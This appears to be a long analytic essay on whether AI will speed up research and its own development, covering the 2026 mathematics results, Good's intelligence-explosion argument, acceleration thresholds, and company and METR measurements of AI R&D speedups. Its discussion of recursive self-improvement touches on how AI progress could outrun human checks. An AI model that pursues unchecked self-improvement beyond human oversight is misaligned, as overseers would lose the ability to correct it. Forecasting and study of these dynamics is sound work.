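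Because five per cent is so little, pointing to fields that machines can't automate is a weaker objection to the argument. But the simulation starts with software research already fully automated and does not predict when, or whether, that will happen. Davidson and colleagues report that the result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough, which leaves open how fast it will advance.

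### Earlier methods of inventing

AI would not be the first new method of inventing. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches used almost that phrase for hybrid corn. Breeders had learned to inbreed separate lines of corn and then cross them for higher yields, and they could repeat the procedure to produce a new variety for each region. Companies such as General Electric set up industrial laboratories where salaried scientists invented full-time, so a firm no longer had to wait for a lone inventor. The computer then gave almost every science a new way to test ideas. All three changed how people made discoveries, either across a whole field or in general, and American growth stayed near 2 per cent throughout.

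The figures from Bloom and colleagues make this record more damaging to the case for AI. They found research productivity falling for corn, among other crops, so even a celebrated method of inventing did not stop ideas about seeds from getting harder to find. Chip designers had a very favourable feedback loop, in which their work kept improving a tool they used, and they still needed 18 times as many people. Without new methods, growth might have slowed. If so, AI could be the latest in a series of inventions that each sustained 2 per cent growth for a few more decades, and a forecaster who expected more from it would be making a mistake that forecasters could also have made in 1900 and 1960.

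The usual reply is that people still did the scarce part of the work. A computer can invert a matrix (a routine calculation on a table of numbers) very quickly, but Jones points out that a person has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A better tool makes each member of $S$ more productive, but $S$ still consists of people. If $\lambda/\phi$ is 0.32, a tool that made every researcher ten times as productive would eventually roughly double the economy's productivity, and growth would then return to the rate set by the number of researchers. If machines replaced the researchers, growth would no longer depend on how many people do research.

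This reply explains the record but is not fully convincing, because the scarce part of research has changed before. Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" was a job title, and a shortage of people to do calculations delayed work in astronomy and engineering. Machines removed that shortage, and the scarce part became deciding what to calculate. If AI can decide that too, the next shortage may be of laboratory time, patients, or people able to judge whether a result is useful. The historical objection fails only if research no longer has to wait on people for anything important. AI has come closest to this in mathematics.

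### Thirty-two problems in six months

For most of the history of mathematics, finding proofs was the bottleneck. To measure how much this has changed, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted solutions among the top 100. In the six months to early December 2026, AI systems and people working with them resolved 32. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the best year had four. The average rate was at least seventy times higher than in that earlier period.

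Ranking problems by mentions probably favors the recent period somewhat, because problems collect more mentions the longer they stay open. Only a very large bias could account for a factor of seventy, though. The rate also can't last on this list, which has at most 68 problems left, and fewer once earlier solutions are subtracted.

The best known of the 32 is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November while working with Claude. According to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the proof is more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge released it as millions of lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem,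 which concerns the equations for fluid flow, and a dispute about credit followed.

The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI published work on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of these were full solutions and another 27 per cent settled special cases. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired fourteen within days, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and the model made progress on roughly one in eleven.

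Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for each result cost between $100 and $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each success cost about $1,100 to $11,000, excluding the cost of training the model. Even the upper figure is roughly a month's pay for an American professor, who might work on one such problem for years.

Most of the new AI results in mathematics are general proofs, the kind of work that mathematicians thought required insight. A computer can search a great many cases for a counterexample, a single case that shows a general claim to be false, but counterexamples made up only 21 per cent of OpenAI's October results. In djbinder's wider list of 300 problems, they made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of what people had found in the previous decade.

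But people had already chosen the questions. A list of much-discussed open problems contains only questions that someone has stated precisely and many others have found interesting, and OpenAI's staff supplied the 4,000 problems. The 2026 results therefore show that machines can do one part of invention, finding answers, far faster than people. They provide much less evidence about whether a machine could have thought of the Riemann hypothesis or known that it was worth 150 years of effort.

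### From proofs to productivity

A proof adds to $A$ in the idea production equation only if someone eventually uses it to produce something. One of the October results is a way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, in slightly fewer steps than the standard method. For a signal with a billion data points, the saving would be on the order of one step in a trillion. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but argues that this is normal for mathematical progress. Aaronson expects that the relevant mathematicians would find all sorts of uses for the new ideas once they understood them.

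Someone reading ten pages an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need more than twelve years to finish the 250,000-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) centre their attack on OpenAI's release on this reading burden. They have argued since 1979 that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read it, criticised it and worked it into what they already know. People have a fixed amount of attention for this work, and DeMillo and Lipton, who call the release "industrial pollution", think hundreds of unreadable manuscripts use it up.

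DeMillo and Lipton are right that attention becomes scarcer when proofs are easy to produce, as earlier methods of inventing would suggest. The argument is weaker as a claim about economic growth, because an engineer can use a faster algorithm without reading the proof that it works. AI systems might also read and apply one another's results, a possibility that Aaronson mentions without enthusiasm. If they can do that well, human attention will no longer limit how much the economy can use, though it will still limit how much people understand. The 2026 results do not yet show whether AI systems can do this well.

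### Why mathematics may be a special case

Mathematics suits current AI unusually well because it requires no experiments, so a system can work at the speed of its chips, and because answers can often be checked quickly and with certainty. A program can test any proposed answer to the open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection, even though nobody knew an answer when Epoch AI chose them. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding such a grid is very hard, but a computer can check one in a moment by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

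When a program can check answers, developers can reward a model for correct ones during training without paying an expert to mark them. After training, a laboratory can use a system that fails ten times out of eleven, because the program picks out the successes. Even in mathematics, people still have to do some of the checking, because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement but not that the statement means what mathematicians intended.

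Much research has no such test. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended research and write it up as papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. They plan to repeat this first round of tests with newer models, and the history of AI in mathematics suggests that the gap may not last. Still, the agents failed at choosing and judging research, work that OpenAI's staff and the mathematical community had done in advance for the 372 problems.

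Other fields differ in how long it takes to find out whether something works. A programmer can run new software at once. A chip designer can simulate a circuit but eventually has to have the chip made, and a corn breeder gets one harvest per growing season. Medicine is among the slowest, because the only sure way to learn whether a drug helps people over several years is to give it to them and wait that long. Anthropic's search for new enzymes ran into a milder version of this problem. The agents found their candidate in less than a day, but months later nobody knew what it did.

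Suppose that finding a promising drug takes four years and testing it in patients takes eight. AI that made the first stage instantaneous would shorten the whole process by only a third. But AI could also increase the number of drugs that arrive each year, because most candidates that enter human trials fail. If it raised the success rate from one in ten to two in ten by choosing better candidates, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs, though each would still take eight years to test. Companies could also run more trials at once, as far as their money and the number of willing patients allowed.

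Kapoor and colleagues think the discussion too often stops at naming clinical trials as the bottleneck. They would rather ask what prevents faster testing, including testing by computer simulation, and how regulators would have to change. A simulation that reliably predicted how a drug affects patients would make medicine much more like mathematics, since a system could test thousands of candidates overnight. But researchers would first have to check the simulation's predictions against results in real patients, and for the first generation of drugs that would take as long as clinical trials do now.

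## AI that improves AI: the argument and its conditions

AI research is more like mathematics than medicine because researchers can write a new training method as a program and test it on a computer. Unlike a proof or a drug, the improved AI it produces is also a better researcher. If this recursive self-improvement worked well enough, AI progress could keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers stopped growing.

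### Good's argument and its gap

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected such machines to design all later ones, and added, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The reasoning runs as follows:

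1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Each new machine could design a better one in turn.
5. There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from the definition, and step 4, which Good left implicit, is plausible. But step 5 does not follow from step 4, because a series of improvements can continue forever and still add up to very little.

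The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the assumption missing from Good's argument the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine were 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, intelligence would rise more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But Chalmers also considers a case in which a 10 per cent gain allows a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine would still be better than its designer, as Good said, but even an endless series of them would end up only about 21 per cent above the starting point.

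The thesis could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems are not always better designers. Chalmers finds none of these possibilities decisive. He sees a more serious obstacle in the possibility that a disaster or a deliberate choice might stop capable systems from building their successors.

### Four claims that people run together

Cunningham and colleagues separate several ideas that writers often call "recursive self-improvement" without distinction.

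| Claim | Meaning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | Today's AI helps to produce tomorrow's AI | Whether the help makes much difference |
| Automated research | AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost | Whether further improvements get harder faster than AI gets better |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power | How fast and how far it goes |
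| Growth to infinity in finite time | The equations give infinite capability at a definite date | What stops the growth in practice |

Good inferred an explosion from automated research alone. The example of shrinking gains shows that this doesn't follow, because machines do all the designing in it and progress still fades.

Acceleration may not require full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a model in which people always keep some research tasks. In this model, progress can still accelerate without limit if the human share of tasks shrinks fast enough.

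A few successful rounds of self-improvement also do not show that progress will speed up or continue without limit. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of work on self-improving systems, points out that a large gain in one generation need not make the next generation arrive sooner. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) distinguishes systems that improve themselves recursively from systems that can do so without bound. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity, while others use it for any very rapid rise in capability, which adds to the confusion.

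### The acceleration condition

Cunningham and colleagues measure progress by *algorithmic efficiency*. If a new training method reaches the same capability with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. Higher efficiency affects later progress in two ways. It has a direct effect, because past discoveries can make new ones harder or easier to find. It also produces more capable AI, which can do more of the research. Progress accelerates by itself if the two effects add up to more than one:

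$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $A$ is efficiency, $\dot{A}$ is the amount of efficiency that research adds each year, and $C$ is AI capability. Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity. The first term is the direct effect, which equals $1-\phi$ in the idea production equation. The second term is the effect of the loop through AI capability. If 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and 1 per cent more capability raises the yearly additions to efficiency by 0.25 per cent, the second term is 2 × 0.25, or 0.5.

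The threshold is one because the growth rate is the yearly addition divided by the existing level. When the level rises by 1 per cent, the addition also has to rise by 1 per cent to keep the growth rate constant.

The table compares two invented cases with a third that has no AI loop. In each, the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

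| Direct effect + AI loop | Fifth doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 | 7 years | 79 years | 203 years |
| 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 | 21 months | 42 months | 20 years |
| 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 | 7 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

Each doubling takes longer than the one before if the sum is 0.8, and less time if it is 1.2. But even with a sum of 0.8, the loop shortens the ten doublings from about two centuries to two decades, so AI could transform its own field without ever meeting the condition.

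*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar threshold using a reproduction number, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. This number is the strength of the AI loop divided by the rate at which research gets harder. In the two cases above, it is 0.5 ÷ 0.7 = 0.71 and 0.9 ÷ 0.7 = 1.29. People can stay involved as long as their checks and experiments let most of the improvements through. If only half the gains from a loop of 0.9 reached the next system, its effective strength would be 0.45, and progress would fade again.

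In Burtsev's basic model, extra staff and chips speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that AI has crossed the threshold of 1, and a laboratory could cross it before any acceleration became visible. Several laboratories could also cross it together. If two laboratories each had a reproduction number of 0.8 alone, and each gained 0.3 from the other's improvements, the pair would reach 1.1.

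Tadepalli thinks the usual models miss something important by reducing research effort to a single number. In those models, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In Tadepalli's account, acceleration requires AI to become able to do a growing share of research tasks and also to do more work per chip on the tasks it can already do. If the share doesn't grow, research ends up waiting for people, and if work per chip doesn't grow, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Both kinds of progress have to be fast enough, because extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other.

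The elasticities can also change as AI improves, in which case any acceleration may be brief. Suppose training uses half its computing power on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed to 55 per cent of its original level. Making it infinitely efficient cuts the total to 50 per cent, so overall efficiency can at most double.

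### Software, chip design and chip production

Most of this debate concerns software, but AI could also improve the machines it runs on. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The probabilities below are their rough estimates of how likely progress would be to accelerate once AI had taken over the work, leaving aside regulation and conflict.

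| Loop | Work AI would take over | Main delay | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Chance with the loops above it | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip design | Research at firms such as Nvidia and TSMC | Many months to adapt factories and make chips | 65% | 75% | A millionfold |
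| Chip production | Mining, and building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | 90% | A hundred-thousandfold |

The chip production loop is the slowest, but it is also the most likely to reach the threshold. Twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and factories, so this loop would start close to the threshold even without better robots, unless raw materials ran short. The software loop lacks this advantage because it depends entirely on finding new ideas.

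The authors expect AI to take over software first, because AI companies can record their own researchers at work, train AI on the records, and get results quickly. Hardware research would come later, because much of the knowledge about making chips passes from master to apprentice in other firms, and the experiments take place in the physical world. Chip production would come last because it needs advanced robots.

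In one scenario they consider fairly plausible, software progress surges, then slows after roughly a thousandfold gain. Better chips and more factories then start a second acceleration, which is slow at first. A weak software loop would therefore delay self-improvement without ruling it out. Several loops that would fade alone can accelerate together, as in the example of chips and software reinforcing each other.

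The estimates of room to improve are much less certain than the order of the loops. The trillionfold estimate for software is the product of two factors. The first is a guess that the first AI to match top human experts will need 100,000 times as much computation for training as a person uses to learn. The second, ten million, is a very uncertain estimate of how far software could go beyond the brain's efficiency.

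### How long each round takes

When the sum is 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a similar process in 1985. If AIs doing research took two years to double the speed of computers, they would need only one year for the next doubling once they ran on the faster computers. The doublings after that would take six months, then three, and so on, so their speed would grow without limit within four years.

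In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows what has to be true for AI that improves AI to cause an intelligence explosion. A laboratory has to develop an improvement and build it into a new system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the *generation time*. The usual equations leave it out because they treat improvement as continuous, as though every tiny gain sped up research at once.

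If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite, however large the gains are. Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero length fast enough for their total length to be finite. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would all be over within two years. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would not shrink fast enough, because their total length grows without limit. The size of the gains matters much less, since infinitely many rounds that each add the same small amount would also make capability infinite.

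In the accelerating case, the eleventh doubling would take three months, about as long as Forethought allows for training a new model. After that, progress would match the equations only if each new model brought more than one doubling. A company might manage that, so progress could keep accelerating, but it would never reach infinity. Ord concludes that a strong loop normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, a result the standard equations almost rule out.

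Generation time, the time one round of improvement takes, varies widely. An AI agent can take only seconds to rewrite the software that gives it instructions and tools, while designing a better training process takes months and developing a new method of printing chips might take decades. The shortest rounds change only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of improvements. Ord therefore thinks it plausible that growth would speed up while AI replaced slow human steps, then continue at a high but steady rate once generation time could fall no further, and finally level off. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, also expect natural limits to make the growth curve S-shaped, but nobody knows at what level it would flatten.

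In Burtsev's model, the generation time can limit how fast even a strong loop improves. If each cycle takes three months and multiplies a gain by 1.29, the gain takes at least eight months to double, no matter how many chips or researchers the laboratory adds.

Self-improvement could still be fast. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would fit a decade of progress into each year. A few months of measurements also can't show which kind of growth is under way, because the feedback loop may strengthen or weaken later.

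### Lathes, chips and the claim of novelty

Recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense of a technology helping to improve itself, is not unique to AI. Machinists use lathes to make parts for better lathes. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better chips, which run better tools for designing chips. AI research also had such loops before language models. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* notes that researchers once worked out the training formulas for each family of neural networks by hand. Software that automated this work helped to set off the boom in deep learning, the method behind current AI.

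The historical record for such loops is discouraging. The chip industry has needed more and more researchers even as its design tools have improved, as one would expect of a loop well below the threshold.

The feedback loop could be stronger for AI than for earlier tools. A better lathe helps a machinist shape metal but not decide what to build. As cutting gets faster, deciding takes up more of the total time, and each further improvement to the lathe matters less. An AI system could in principle help with every part of AI research, including choosing experiments and interpreting the results, so its contribution could keep growing as it improved.

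The other difference is that AI would remove the human step, which limited the pace of every earlier loop. If AI did all the research, each gain in efficiency would let the same chips run more AI researchers. But the human step remains as long as any essential part of the work requires a person.

Other constraints would remain, because ideas would still get harder to find, training would take time, and factories would have to be built. AI Prospects describes today's process as people combining many specialised tools, rather than one machine redesigning itself. This description makes the process look more like the older loops than Good's argument suggests. The history of chip design is therefore a reasonable guide to AI research for now, but becomes a worse one as people do a smaller share of the work.

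### Reasons the loop might stay weak

AI researchers might run short of computing power for experiments long before they run short of ideas. If every idea needs a large test, ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting to use them. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how far research labour can replace computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Tadepalli's model leaves out this bottleneck, which makes acceleration easier to reach in the model.

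More efficient software would ease the shortage by letting the same chips run more experiments. Better researchers might also choose their experiments more carefully, and an AI company with better products can buy more chips. But many past improvements have helped most in very large training runs. If future ones do too, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could discover excellent methods and be unable to use them fully. This record may be misleading, though, because companies expected to have more computing power every year and so had little reason to look for methods that work well without that growth.

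A different worry is that AI will improve mainly at tasks whose answers a program can check. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that help with AI research *narrow capability* and those that matter to the wider economy *broad capability*. Only narrow capability appears in the acceleration condition. An AI system might become very good at making training programs run faster, which a computer can measure, but stay mediocre at running a business or judging what a patient needs. AI research would then accelerate, but economic growth could stay near 2 per cent.

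The usual reply is that progress in a narrow field may spread to other fields. A system good only at optimising software might discover how models can learn from very few examples, which would help them in almost every field. This is possible, but the acceleration condition doesn't guarantee it. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current kinds of AI good at work that nobody can grade reliably. This objection matters more for economic growth than the shortage of chips does, because money can buy chips.

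Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that models will become central to their own development but expects friction to use up much of the gain. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert describes three sources of loss:

- Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test, whereas the best researchers balance many aims at once.
- Thousands of similar agents repeat one another's ideas, and few people could think of 300 useful tasks for them every day.
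- People in a company will continue to argue over who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

The second point draws on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a tenth of a project can't be split among agents, even 10,000 of them can't finish it more than ten times as fast as one could. But the difficulty of inventing tasks may be temporary, since agents in Anthropic's enzyme search opened many of the tasks themselves. Lambert also wrote in 2026 that it was unclear what models would master that year beyond coding and using computers. That year's mathematical proofs are evidence against Lambert's caution about new abilities, but they fit the point about narrowness because a program can check proofs.

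Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. How it looks depends largely on the scale used to measure it. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A loop can also suffer losses and stay above the threshold. One with a strength of 1.5 that lost 40 per cent of it would still have 0.9, enough for acceleration in the example above.

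Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, doubt that recursive self-improvement will arrive at a single moment. They note that AI developers already rely heavily on AI, and they expect its role to keep growing gradually. They also argue that more research does not always bring more new ideas, because AI researchers have often crowded into popular approaches and neglected others, including neural networks for many years.

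The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very fast AI progress, agrees about gradual change and the risk of conformity. But its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that continuous growth can still be extremely fast. The face of Mount Everest is continuous too, it says, "but you still wouldn't want to ski down it." The reply is right on this point. In the invented case with a sum of 1.2, efficiency never jumps, yet the tenth doubling takes less than a third as long as the first. But the Everest comparison shows only that gradual change can be rapid, and gives no reason to expect the sum to exceed one.

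Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI affects the world mainly through its use, so slow adoption would delay its effects even if methods improved very rapidly. The AI Futures Project answers that AI companies face little regulation and have staff who are unusually skilled at using AI. Slow adoption in hospitals and factories would therefore do little to slow the loop, which runs inside the AI companies.

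## How far AI now speeds up AI research

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much their own models speed up their research. These figures range from no significant effect to a twelvefold gain, partly because the companies measure different things. A researcher who writes four times as much code may get only twice as many useful results, and a company with twice as many results may not improve its models twice as fast.

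### What researchers report

The easiest way to measure the speedup is to ask people, but they can badly misjudge their own speed. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly allowed or barred AI use on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools they used are long out of date, so the slowdown is no guide to current systems, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to be careful with surveys.

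In more recent surveys, workers report large gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 METR survey in which technical workers put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, then its best model. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

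Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks for basic details about Anthropic's staff survey, such as the exact question and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that by May Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's new code. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR (2026) suggests some possible reasons in a July note. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function. It may also help most with low-stakes programs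 that nobody would have written before, and that are worth perhaps 5 to 20 per cent as much as ordinary code.

### Tests with a fixed goal

Tests on specific research tasks don't rely on self-assessment. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

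In a larger project, Anthropic asked agents to find ways for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant that the stronger model did only as well as its supervisor, and 100 per cent meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

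Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff. It chose 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It gave Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

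This does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so a model with the same judgement as the researchers should win more than half the time. The difference between the two models is more informative, but it is only about 17 of the 129 cases, and a Claude judge may prefer the kind of answer Claude gives.

OpenAI's figures mostly describe how much its researchers use AI. In July 2026 the company reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents internally had grown a hundredfold in six months, so the share must have started at 1 per cent or less. The figure also measures how much computing the agents use, which could rise quickly even if they contributed little.

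Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in September that its agents did three days' work for every day its human researchers worked. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such measures. In November, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported a success rate of 46 per cent on delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. Agents that can sometimes do several days' work may therefore still fail at tasks that take a few hours, and someone has to check which results are reliable.

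### Shadow evaluations

In most of these tests, someone had already decided what counted as success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when agents have to decide this for themselves. The team, led from Princeton University, took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model differ from the data it was built for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate credits for experiments. It also had full access to the web, but could not look up the original findings because they were not yet public. The papers' authors then graded its attempt. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a *shadow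 evaluation*.

The authors rejected both attempts, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but they abandoned the most ambitious of these hypotheses after small tests on invented or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of looking for a better approach. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

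In a run on the second question, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, using OpenAI's own agent software. It overspent instead, using up its budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the attempts, and they had spent months on their own approaches to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had restricted Claude Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research. Still, the graders mainly complained about unfounded conclusions and badly chosen data, which are hard to attribute to a difference in taste.

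The larger uncertainty is how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If that is right, agents could speed up AI development a great deal even if they fail every shadow evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended.

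### Whether whole companies are moving faster

A more direct measure is how quickly the models improve. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That was five points above the previous best, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or about four months' progress at the earlier rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record a few days later. The record was above trend, but one or two high scores are weak evidence of a lasting change in speed.

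The most thorough study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

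The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the index, on which scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may arise because older scores understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look too fast, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

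It is harder still to work out how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably contributed when it began in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the unusually large jump in capability of the model Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic's statement that the gains it could identify came from human research, not AI assistance. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved to confirm this.

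Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might well be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

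In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that doubling a company's overall pace of progress would require a much larger gain in each researcher's productivity. Some progress comes from using more computing power in training, so better methods would have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to account for all of the acceleration. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as people. If the two matter equally, researchers' productivity has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra settles on roughly ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

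On the same assumptions, the fourfold gain in the March poll would make methods improve twice as fast but speed up overall progress by only a half to two-thirds. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview, quoted by METR, that the overall gain was "well short of" double.

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of capability rose at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

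In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nonetheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The two statements may be compatible. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes the process as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which can happen without progress speeding up. More frequent releases also don't necessarily mean that models improve faster over a year. But the interview came several weeks after the report, and the company's position may have changed by then.

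### Would the speed-up sustain itself?

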